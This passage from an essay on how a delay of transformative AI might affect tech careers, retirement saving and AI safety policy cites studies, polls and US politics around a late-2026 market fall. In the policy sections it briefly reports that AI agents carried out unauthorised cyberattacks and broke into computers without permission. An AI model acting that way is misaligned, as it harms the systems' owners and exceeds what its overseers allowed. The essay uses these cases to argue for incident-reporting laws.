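Engineers suffered the loss, while managers who started in ICT did about as well as managers who started in other sectors. Hombert and Matray therefore suspect that technical skills learned during the boom quickly became obsolete. They called their evidence suggestive in 2019 but are more confident in the latest version of the paper. Hombert and Matray (2026), in *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation*, add that investors' money went disproportionately to the companies whose workers would later lose most. A large funding round is therefore weak evidence that a job will teach lasting skills.

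The French records leave out some of the winners because they contain no data on share options and omit people who moved abroad or paid themselves only in dividends. Assigning each company's profits to its chief executive or its skilled employees hardly changed the result, but that method would miss a large rise in share prices.

### Students left computing for longer than employers did

US students reacted to the bust more strongly than employers. At universities that award doctorates in computer science, new undergraduate majors fell from 15,958 in autumn 2000 to 7,915 in autumn 2007, according to the Computing Research Association's *Enrollments and Degree Production at US CS Departments Drop Further in 2006-07* (2008). Total enrolment fell 49% from its peak. Yet the industry was hiring at its pre-crash rate again by 2004, according to Stanford University's *What happened during the downturn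 in the 2000s?* By 2005 computing graduates had better job prospects than graduates in any other discipline. Students stayed away because they remembered the crash and feared that companies would automate programming or move it abroad.

The best time to begin a computing degree was a few years after the dot-com bust, when few others wanted one. Students who ignored the fear did well, and the others eventually came back. The average computer science department had 398 majors in 2001, 192 in 2006 and 721 in 2015, according to the National Academies' *Assessing and Responding to the Growth of Computer Science Undergraduate Enrollments* (2018).

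This time students began to leave computer science before AI shares fell. Undergraduate enrolment in the subject at four-year US colleges dropped 12.4% in autumn 2026, according to preliminary data in Higher Ed Dive's *Undergraduate enrollment inched up this fall, while master’s dips 3.7%* (2026). *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Rembert, 2026) reports that enrolment fell over two years by 18.4% among undergraduates and 27.1% among graduate students. Visa problems probably explain part of the graduate decline. Engineering enrolment grew by more than 6% over the past year, so students have not turned against technical subjects in general.

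The fear of automation is also better founded than it was in 2004. Unemployment among recent computer science graduates was 7% in 2024, among the highest rates for any subject, and AI systems now write much of the code at AI companies. Whether students can count on a repeat of the last recovery therefore depends on why transformative AI is late. If AI coding tools stop improving well short of replacing programmers, employers may again face a shortage of graduates. If the tools keep improving while investment falls, many junior programming jobs may never return.

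### Would AI workers fare the same way?

AI workers may do much better than the French engineers because of their shares. Anthropic employees' charitable pledges, with the company's matching gifts, are worth tens of billions of dollars, so a 6% gap in later wages would matter little to many of them. Someone who joined a less successful company at the peak of the market, or who holds shares that nobody will buy, doesn't have that wealth to make up for lower wages.

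AI researchers' skills could become obsolete even faster than dotcom engineers' skills did, because AI companies are trying to automate AI research. High pay for technical skill may not last even if the technology succeeds. In *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026) found that new technologies need highly skilled workers at first but depend on them less as the technologies get older.

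People who avoid the AI industry may also lose ground. Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) quotes research in which US wages grew more slowly after 2022 in occupations that generative AI can affect. By 2026, wages were roughly 8% lower in fully exposed occupations than in unexposed ones, although the research does not establish that AI was the cause. In France, most of the comparison group worked in sectors that the dotcom bust had barely touched, but a software engineer who leaves AI for accounting in 2027 may face the same pressure on pay there.

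For most AI workers, the French results are a reason to keep learning things that will stay useful when the tools change, such as statistics, management or the workings of an industry that uses AI, but only a weak reason to turn down a good AI job.

### Retirement saving

Some people who expect transformative AI soon have stopped saving for old age. Elon Musk has advised people not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in like 10 or 20 years", according to GOBankingRates' *Elon Musk Says You Don’t Need To Worry About Saving for Retirement*. Denkenberger (2025), in *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, proposes that people instead estimate the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time they retire, and save that percentage of what they would otherwise save. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast from before November 2026 gave a 10% chance that arrival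 would take more than 25 years, so under this rule someone retiring in 25 years would save a tenth of the normal amount.

Whether this is enough depends on how badly a person would suffer from poverty in old age. The table applies the rule to someone who would normally save 15% of income and compares the result with the best saving rate under two assumptions about the value of money. It assumes savings are useless once transformative AI arrives.

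| Chance that AI has not arrived by retirement | Denkenberger's rule | An extra dollar is worth twice as much at half the income | An extra dollar is worth eight times as much at half the income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13.5% | 13.7% | 14.6% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.3% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 7.6% |

The rule is nearly right under the milder assumption, but someone who greatly fears poverty should save about half the normal amount even with a 90% chance that AI arrives first.

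Saving too little can cost more than saving too much. Suppose a 35-year-old saves nothing for ten years instead of $15,000 a year, and investments earn 5% a year after inflation. If transformative AI has still not arrived when they are 65, they will have about $500,000 less for retirement. To make that up, they would have to save about $30,000 a year from age 45, instead of $15,000. By contrast, someone who saves $15,000 a year and sees AI make money useless after three years has given up $45,000 of spending.

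There are good objections to this comparison. The person who stopped saving had an extra $150,000 to spend while young, and a state pension may limit the hardship later. The post *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* claims that people in their thirties or younger will usually benefit more from spending a dollar now than after 2050. Saving too much has a further drawback for someone who wants to reduce the danger from AI, because the $45,000 could have paid for a year of urgent work. How much that person should save depends heavily on how likely they think early arrival is.

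But savings could also be more useful after an early arrival, so saving heavily could turn out to be a benefit. In *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, Todd (2024) recommends large savings because he expects human wages to collapse. A reader of *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* replied that saving $1,000 would probably be better than spending it if it could grow to $1 million by 2040, but was unsure whether capital would still be worth anything.

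These arguments support a basic level of retirement saving for nearly everyone, with more room for choice above that level. Someone who has saved very little because they expected transformative AI soon should resume saving before working out the ideal rate. Retirement accounts can be useful even to people who expect AI early. According to a reply to *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, US means tests generally ignore these accounts, and the law protects a 401(k), a common workplace retirement account, from creditors if its holder loses a lawsuit. Emergency savings should still stay somewhere easier to reach.

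### Debt and company shares

Todd also suggests that long-term, fixed-rate debt could pay off in an AI boom, since the borrower can invest the money while the repayments stay the same. If the boom is delayed, the borrower faces the same problem as AI companies with compute contracts. Someone who borrows $100,000 for ten years at 7% to buy AI shares must repay about $14,200 a year, even if the shares lose half their value. A fixed-rate mortgage on an affordable home is much safer, because the owner has somewhere to live whether AI comes early or late.

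Owning AI shares can protect people who might lose their jobs to AI. One reader of Denkenberger's post planned to buy them for this reason, and another advised some diversification. For employees of AI companies, however, these shares add to the risk. Suppose an engineer earns $300,000 a year and holds $1 million of her employer's shares. If a slump halves the share price and she spends a year out of work, she loses $800,000. If she had sold half the shares before the slump, she would have lost $550,000, ignoring tax.

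Employees who cannot sell their shares yet, as at Anthropic, can at least avoid committing the proceeds in advance. Someone who takes on a large mortgage or promises a big donation based on the current share price may have to pay for it from their salary.

### Children and exhaustion

People can make up for missed savings by saving more later, but those who postpone having children may become unable to have them. The median forecast for transformative AI can keep moving later as the years pass, so a couple who decided to wait until the future looked clearer could wait through most of their thirties while their chance of having a child declined. A couple who want children and have delayed only because they expected AI by 2028 should reconsider as soon as their forecast moves later. For people who fear that AI will be catastrophic whenever it arrives, a later date does not settle the moral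 question of whether to have children.

Years of urgent work can also exhaust people before the work is finished. Suppose a researcher does 30% more than a sustainable amount of work for two years and is too exhausted to work for the next year. She has done 2.6 years' worth of work after two years, but a colleague working at a sustainable pace catches up about seven months later. Her faster pace was better only if transformative AI arrived before then. These numbers are invented, and some people can work long hours for much longer than others. Still, a manager who asks a team for extra hours before a major safety test should set a date for returning to normal hours.

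## Would a delay strengthen or weaken the case for AI safety policy?

A delay would probably weaken the case for policies that depend on AI becoming dangerous within a few years, but it would do much less harm to the case for policies that deal with problems people can already see. The effect depends largely on whether models stop improving or only funding runs short. In November 2026 AI shares fell while models kept improving, and calls for regulation grew louder. If shares instead fell because new models had disappointed, opponents of regulation could say that the danger had been imaginary. Policy organisations can prepare for both cases, though most ways of doing so would leave them worse off if AI arrived early.

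### Could a delay discredit people who warned about AI?

Many AI safety advocates got officials to listen by saying that AI would advance faster than most people expected. If the dates they gave pass without transformative AI, or AI shares crash, the public may decide that they were alarmists who fell for a bubble. Toby Ord includes this loss of credibility in his picture of 2035. Other advocates fear that a crash would make AI policy seem less urgent for some years, even if careful forecasters would push their dates back by only a year or two.

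In *Bubble Politics*, written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Leicht explains how a market fall could do political damage even if it provided no evidence about the technology. Experts on advanced AI had shown officials the most impressive test results and investment figures they could find. Officials keep notes of what they are told, so they would notice when the experts changed their story.

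Leicht also expects a crash to change political alliances. Environmental groups, copyright holders and unions lost earlier arguments over permits and subsidies for AI, and they could present the crash as proof that the government had fallen for the industry's promises. Safety groups would struggle to benefit from this backlash, because the right already disliked their proposals for regulation and many people on the left doubted that AI would become as powerful as Silicon Valley claimed. Populists in both parties could attack AI companies while ignoring expert warnings about more powerful systems. AI companies need permits and contracts from governments, so a loss of political support would also frighten investors and could deepen the crash.

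Forecasters who were confident that transformative AI would arrive early would deserve to lose some credibility. Suppose an official trusts two forecasters equally, and one gives a 90% chance that it arrives before 2029 while the other gives 30%. If it has not arrived by then, the official should trust the second forecaster seven times as much as the first, because the second gave that outcome a 70% chance and the first gave it 10%. If it does arrive, the official should trust the first forecaster three times as much as the second.

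Most serious forecasters would lose much less credibility than one who made a bold prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo's distribution from before November 2026 gave a 28% chance that transformative AI would arrive before January 2029. If it didn't, the outcome would favour a sceptic who gave 5% over him by only 1.3 to one. But officials may never have heard of the 28% estimate, and the title *AI 2027* is much easier to remember.

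Some critics within the effective altruism movement would welcome a crash because it could prompt the kind of soul-searching that followed the collapse of FTX. They fear that believers in early AI will reinterpret their failed predictions as successes, or move the date back a year every year. Defenders of AI safety work reply that even a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade justifies the movement's spending on it. This is a good reply to people who think the danger must be certain before anyone acts, but it is weaker against those who think the money would do more good elsewhere, or that the policies themselves could do harm, for example by delaying medical research with systems that were never going to be dangerous.

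How much advocates should reconsider depends on the kind of setback. A fall in share prices is a reason to re-examine claims about revenue and adoption. If models stopped improving for two or three years, advocates would need to re-examine their reasons for expecting transformative AI soon.

### Could a crash make binding rules easier to pass?

Other campaigners see a crash as one of the best chances to restrict AI companies. They argue that executives struggling to keep their companies alive have less time and money for lobbying, that journalists turn against an industry they used to admire, and that politicians become less interested in its promises. For a short period, a coalition of artists, environmentalists, exploited workers and disinformation experts could win rules that the industry would normally block, such as limits on compute, restrictions on collecting training data, and liability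 for harm from AI products.

These campaigners admit that a crash would make it harder to pass rules aimed specifically at AGI, because the public would doubt that AGI was possible. Their argument is largely compatible with the fear of lost credibility, since both suggest that a crash would make laws on liability or data easier to pass and laws on superintelligence harder. The two sides disagree about whether the laws that become easier to pass would do much to prevent a catastrophe. A limit on compute might, whatever voters' reasons for supporting it, but a ban on copying artists' work probably would not.

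The campaigners may also overestimate how weak the industry would be. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta could fund lobbying with revenue from their other businesses. A government that sees AI as a contest with China might rescue the companies instead of restricting them. And voters who lost jobs or pension savings because the industry fell may not want new rules for it.

### The reaction to GPT-5 in late 2025

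GPT-5 disappointed many people who had expected a leap in capability. Leicht thought OpenAI had given the name to a better product, not a more capable frontier model, and reported that policymakers were already asking what the "flop" meant for AI. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X in August 2025 that the "doomer" predictions of a rapid take-off had been wrong, because the leading models had similar scores and none had moved far ahead of the others. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, said that really useful AI agents were about a decade away. The Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from 2030 to 2033 in 2025.

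State lawmakers kept passing AI laws anyway. California enacted SB 53, its law on advanced AI, in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December. Federal attempts to stop such laws failed in Congress. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, recalls that the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That vote came before GPT-5, but the White House tried again afterwards through a defence bill and failed. It then told the Justice Department to act against states that had passed AI laws.

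The disappointment with GPT-5 gave opponents of safety policy a new argument but not the result they wanted. This only weakly tests the fear that safety advocates would lose credibility, because both state bills were well advanced before GPT-5 came out. Both bills also deal mainly with publishing safety plans and reporting incidents, which a legislator can support without believing that AGI is close. Forecasts moved earlier again within months, so nobody learned how officials would treat safety advocates after five years of disappointment.

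### The US elections and the market fall of November 2026

#### Did the elections cause the fall?

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Mollman (2026) reports in *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* that AI shares plunged two days after the election and that Trump blamed the Democratic victory.

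MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, call this a rewriting of history because shares had already fallen in October, when Gartner published its estimate that AI revenue would not cover the industry's spending. Mawson (2026), in *AI rout brewing before Democrats won US mid-terms*, reports that chip shares were 20% below their peak before the vote. NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) adds the interest-rate rise in September and the scandal at Nvidia, though the scandal broke after the first post-election fall.

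Investors could have sold in October because they expected the Democrats to win, so the order of events does not completely rule out the elections as a cause. *From Micron to AMD, AI Stocks Crater* (Kollmann, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft shares each rose 6% on the day after the vote. Investors were betting that fewer new data centres would make existing ones more valuable and curb the companies' spending. The next day, the heaviest losses were at chipmakers and neoclouds, whose growth depends on new construction. UBS thought construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the US data-centre capacity expected in 2028.

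The elections therefore probably set off the 5 November fall in a market that was already weak for other reasons. Martin's *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?* similarly treats politics as a possible trigger for long-standing problems with debt and revenue.

The dispute has political consequences whichever side is right. A crash will help opponents of regulation if voters believe that the threat of regulation destroyed their savings, but it will help people who want to restrict AI companies if voters blame the companies' reckless spending. Trump made the first argument within days, telling Americans that their retirement accounts had fallen because of the election.

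#### Did the fall create an opening for regulation?

Support for regulation was strong before the elections and the November sell-off. Citi counted almost no local bans or pauses on data centres in mid-2025, about 20 by December, and more than 500 by October 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026) reports that at least 22 elected leaders, mostly Democrats, responded within a day by calling for legislation. Later that month, 64% of Americans said in an AP-NORC poll that AI was developing too fast.

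November 2026 is therefore a poor test of the idea that a crash creates an opening, because the opening came before any crash. The industry was outspent, but it did not lose for lack of money. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports $27.9 million of election spending by groups that favour rapid AI development and $44.4 million by safety and populist groups. But the largest pro-industry network had received $75 million from just three sources, so it probably has plenty left for 2028. All 11 candidates whom the populist groups tried to defeat lost, though Democrats were winning almost everywhere that year.

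The events are better evidence that a crash does not always make AI policy less urgent. A month after the sell-off began, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described louder warnings and several new bills in Congress. A new group called Irreplaceable had just started a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement. Models were still improving, and some had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, so opponents could not easily use the fall in share prices to argue that AI had been overhyped.

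Leicht had feared that populists would dismiss the experts, but Senator Bernie Sanders quoted their warnings in the Senate and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. This alliance between populists and experts may last only as long as AI keeps looking powerful.

#### What were people voting for?

Voters supported limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI takeover. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey in which 65% of Americans opposed data centres in their communities. When asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and the industry. A company that paid for its own power and water might win some of these people over without making its models safer.

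In the same survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This fits the view that the issue helped Democrats, but it cannot show how many votes the issue changed. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, treats the results as a demand for rules on AI in general, an interpretation that supports her own AI bill.

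Public support may still not produce a law. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) explains that overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats would need many Republican votes. They could instead attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, but AP found no agreement yet on which rules to include or whether a federal law should override state ones.

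### How could policy organisations adapt?

#### Give ranges instead of single years

Ord advises people to avoid claims that a late arrival would discredit. But if they give a range instead, such as "some time between 2027 and 2050", officials may ignore it when they might have acted on "next year". Those officials would then miss their last chance to prepare if transformative AI arrived in 2027. An organisation can reduce this risk by also giving the chance of early arrival and asking for something specific this year. For example, it could say that there is a one-in-five chance of arrival within five years and that the government should therefore hire model testers now.

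People who predicted transformative AI by a year that has since passed have a harder problem. Leicht advises advocates whose platform depended on very fast progress to stay quiet after a crash and return when interest recovers, because explaining what they meant would only remind officials of the mistake. That may suit an individual with a famous failed prediction. But silence could be disastrous for an organisation if AI arrived early after all, since officials would not hear from it during the months when its advice mattered most. The organisation could instead let colleagues with better forecasting records speak.

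#### Argue from harms that people can already see

AI already causes harms that would still need addressing if transformative AI were delayed. The most useful examples in arguing for safety policy are also evidence of the larger danger. When AI agents break into computers without permission, they do damage now and show that their developers cannot fully control them. A law requiring companies to report such incidents would help regardless of when transformative AI arrives.

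Electricity bills are a more popular subject but have much less to do with AI safety. Congress has limited time for AI. If transformative AI came in 2028, a safety group that had spent 2027 on electricity bills would have gained allies but done little to reduce the risk. Groups that use popular issues to build a coalition should make sure the resulting bill includes testing or incident reporting.

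#### Write laws that can outlast today's companies and methods

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those thresholds fit the industry of 2026. If a new method produced dangerous models with a hundredth of that compute, the law would not cover them. After a bust, the most capable model might also belong to a company with too little revenue for the strictest duties to apply.

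A law could instead cover any model that shows dangerous abilities in certain tests, or let a regulator change the thresholds. Such laws take longer to write and give companies more to dispute in court. If transformative AI arrived early, a crude rule already in force would be more useful than a flexible one that officials were still working out. Legislators can avoid most of this problem by starting with a fixed threshold and requiring a regulator to revise it every year or two.

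#### Build support in both parties and in more countries

A law that depends on one party may not survive the next election. Trump undid the AI policies of his predecessor, Joe Biden (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*). Over ten years, control of the White House and Congress could change several times. Safety groups have some Republican support to build on. In the summer of 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which sets safety and transparency requirements for AI developers. In the August survey, 52% of Republicans opposed data centres in their communities.

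Winning more Republican support would require compromise. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests that Democrats might align their proposals with the White House's March framework, which covers children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education. He warns that they may then struggle to convince their voters that the law deals with all their concerns. If AI arrived early, seeking broad support could result in a weak law or months of lost time.

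If AI arrived in 2027, with US companies still in the lead, a policy expert working in Delhi or Seoul would have been more useful in Washington or Sacramento. But contacts abroad take years to build, and they would matter more if AI arrived later. A group with 20 staff could reasonably send two or three of them abroad now, and more if AI has not arrived by the early predicted dates.

#### Draft proposals before the opening

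Trahan wrote the FRONTIER Act when Republicans controlled Congress and its requirements seemed the best she could hope for. After the elections she could strengthen that bill instead of starting a new one. The stronger version would give independent evaluators access inside the largest AI companies, require reports of near misses, and let the government pause a model if its developer had not dealt with a catastrophic risk. Democrats are also preparing for the 2028 presidential election. ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) describes one group that was already working on AI policy for that election in mid-November.

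Little of the work of preparing drafts is wasted if AI arrives early, because the same text may be needed after a serious accident next year. The main danger is that advocates keep improving an ambitious bill for a future opportunity when they could pass a modest one now. To avoid this, a group could keep a short bill on incident reporting ready for any session of Congress, along with separate drafts for particular events. It might propose liability and independent audits after a market crash in which models have stopped improving, or government power to stop training after an accident involving a powerful model.
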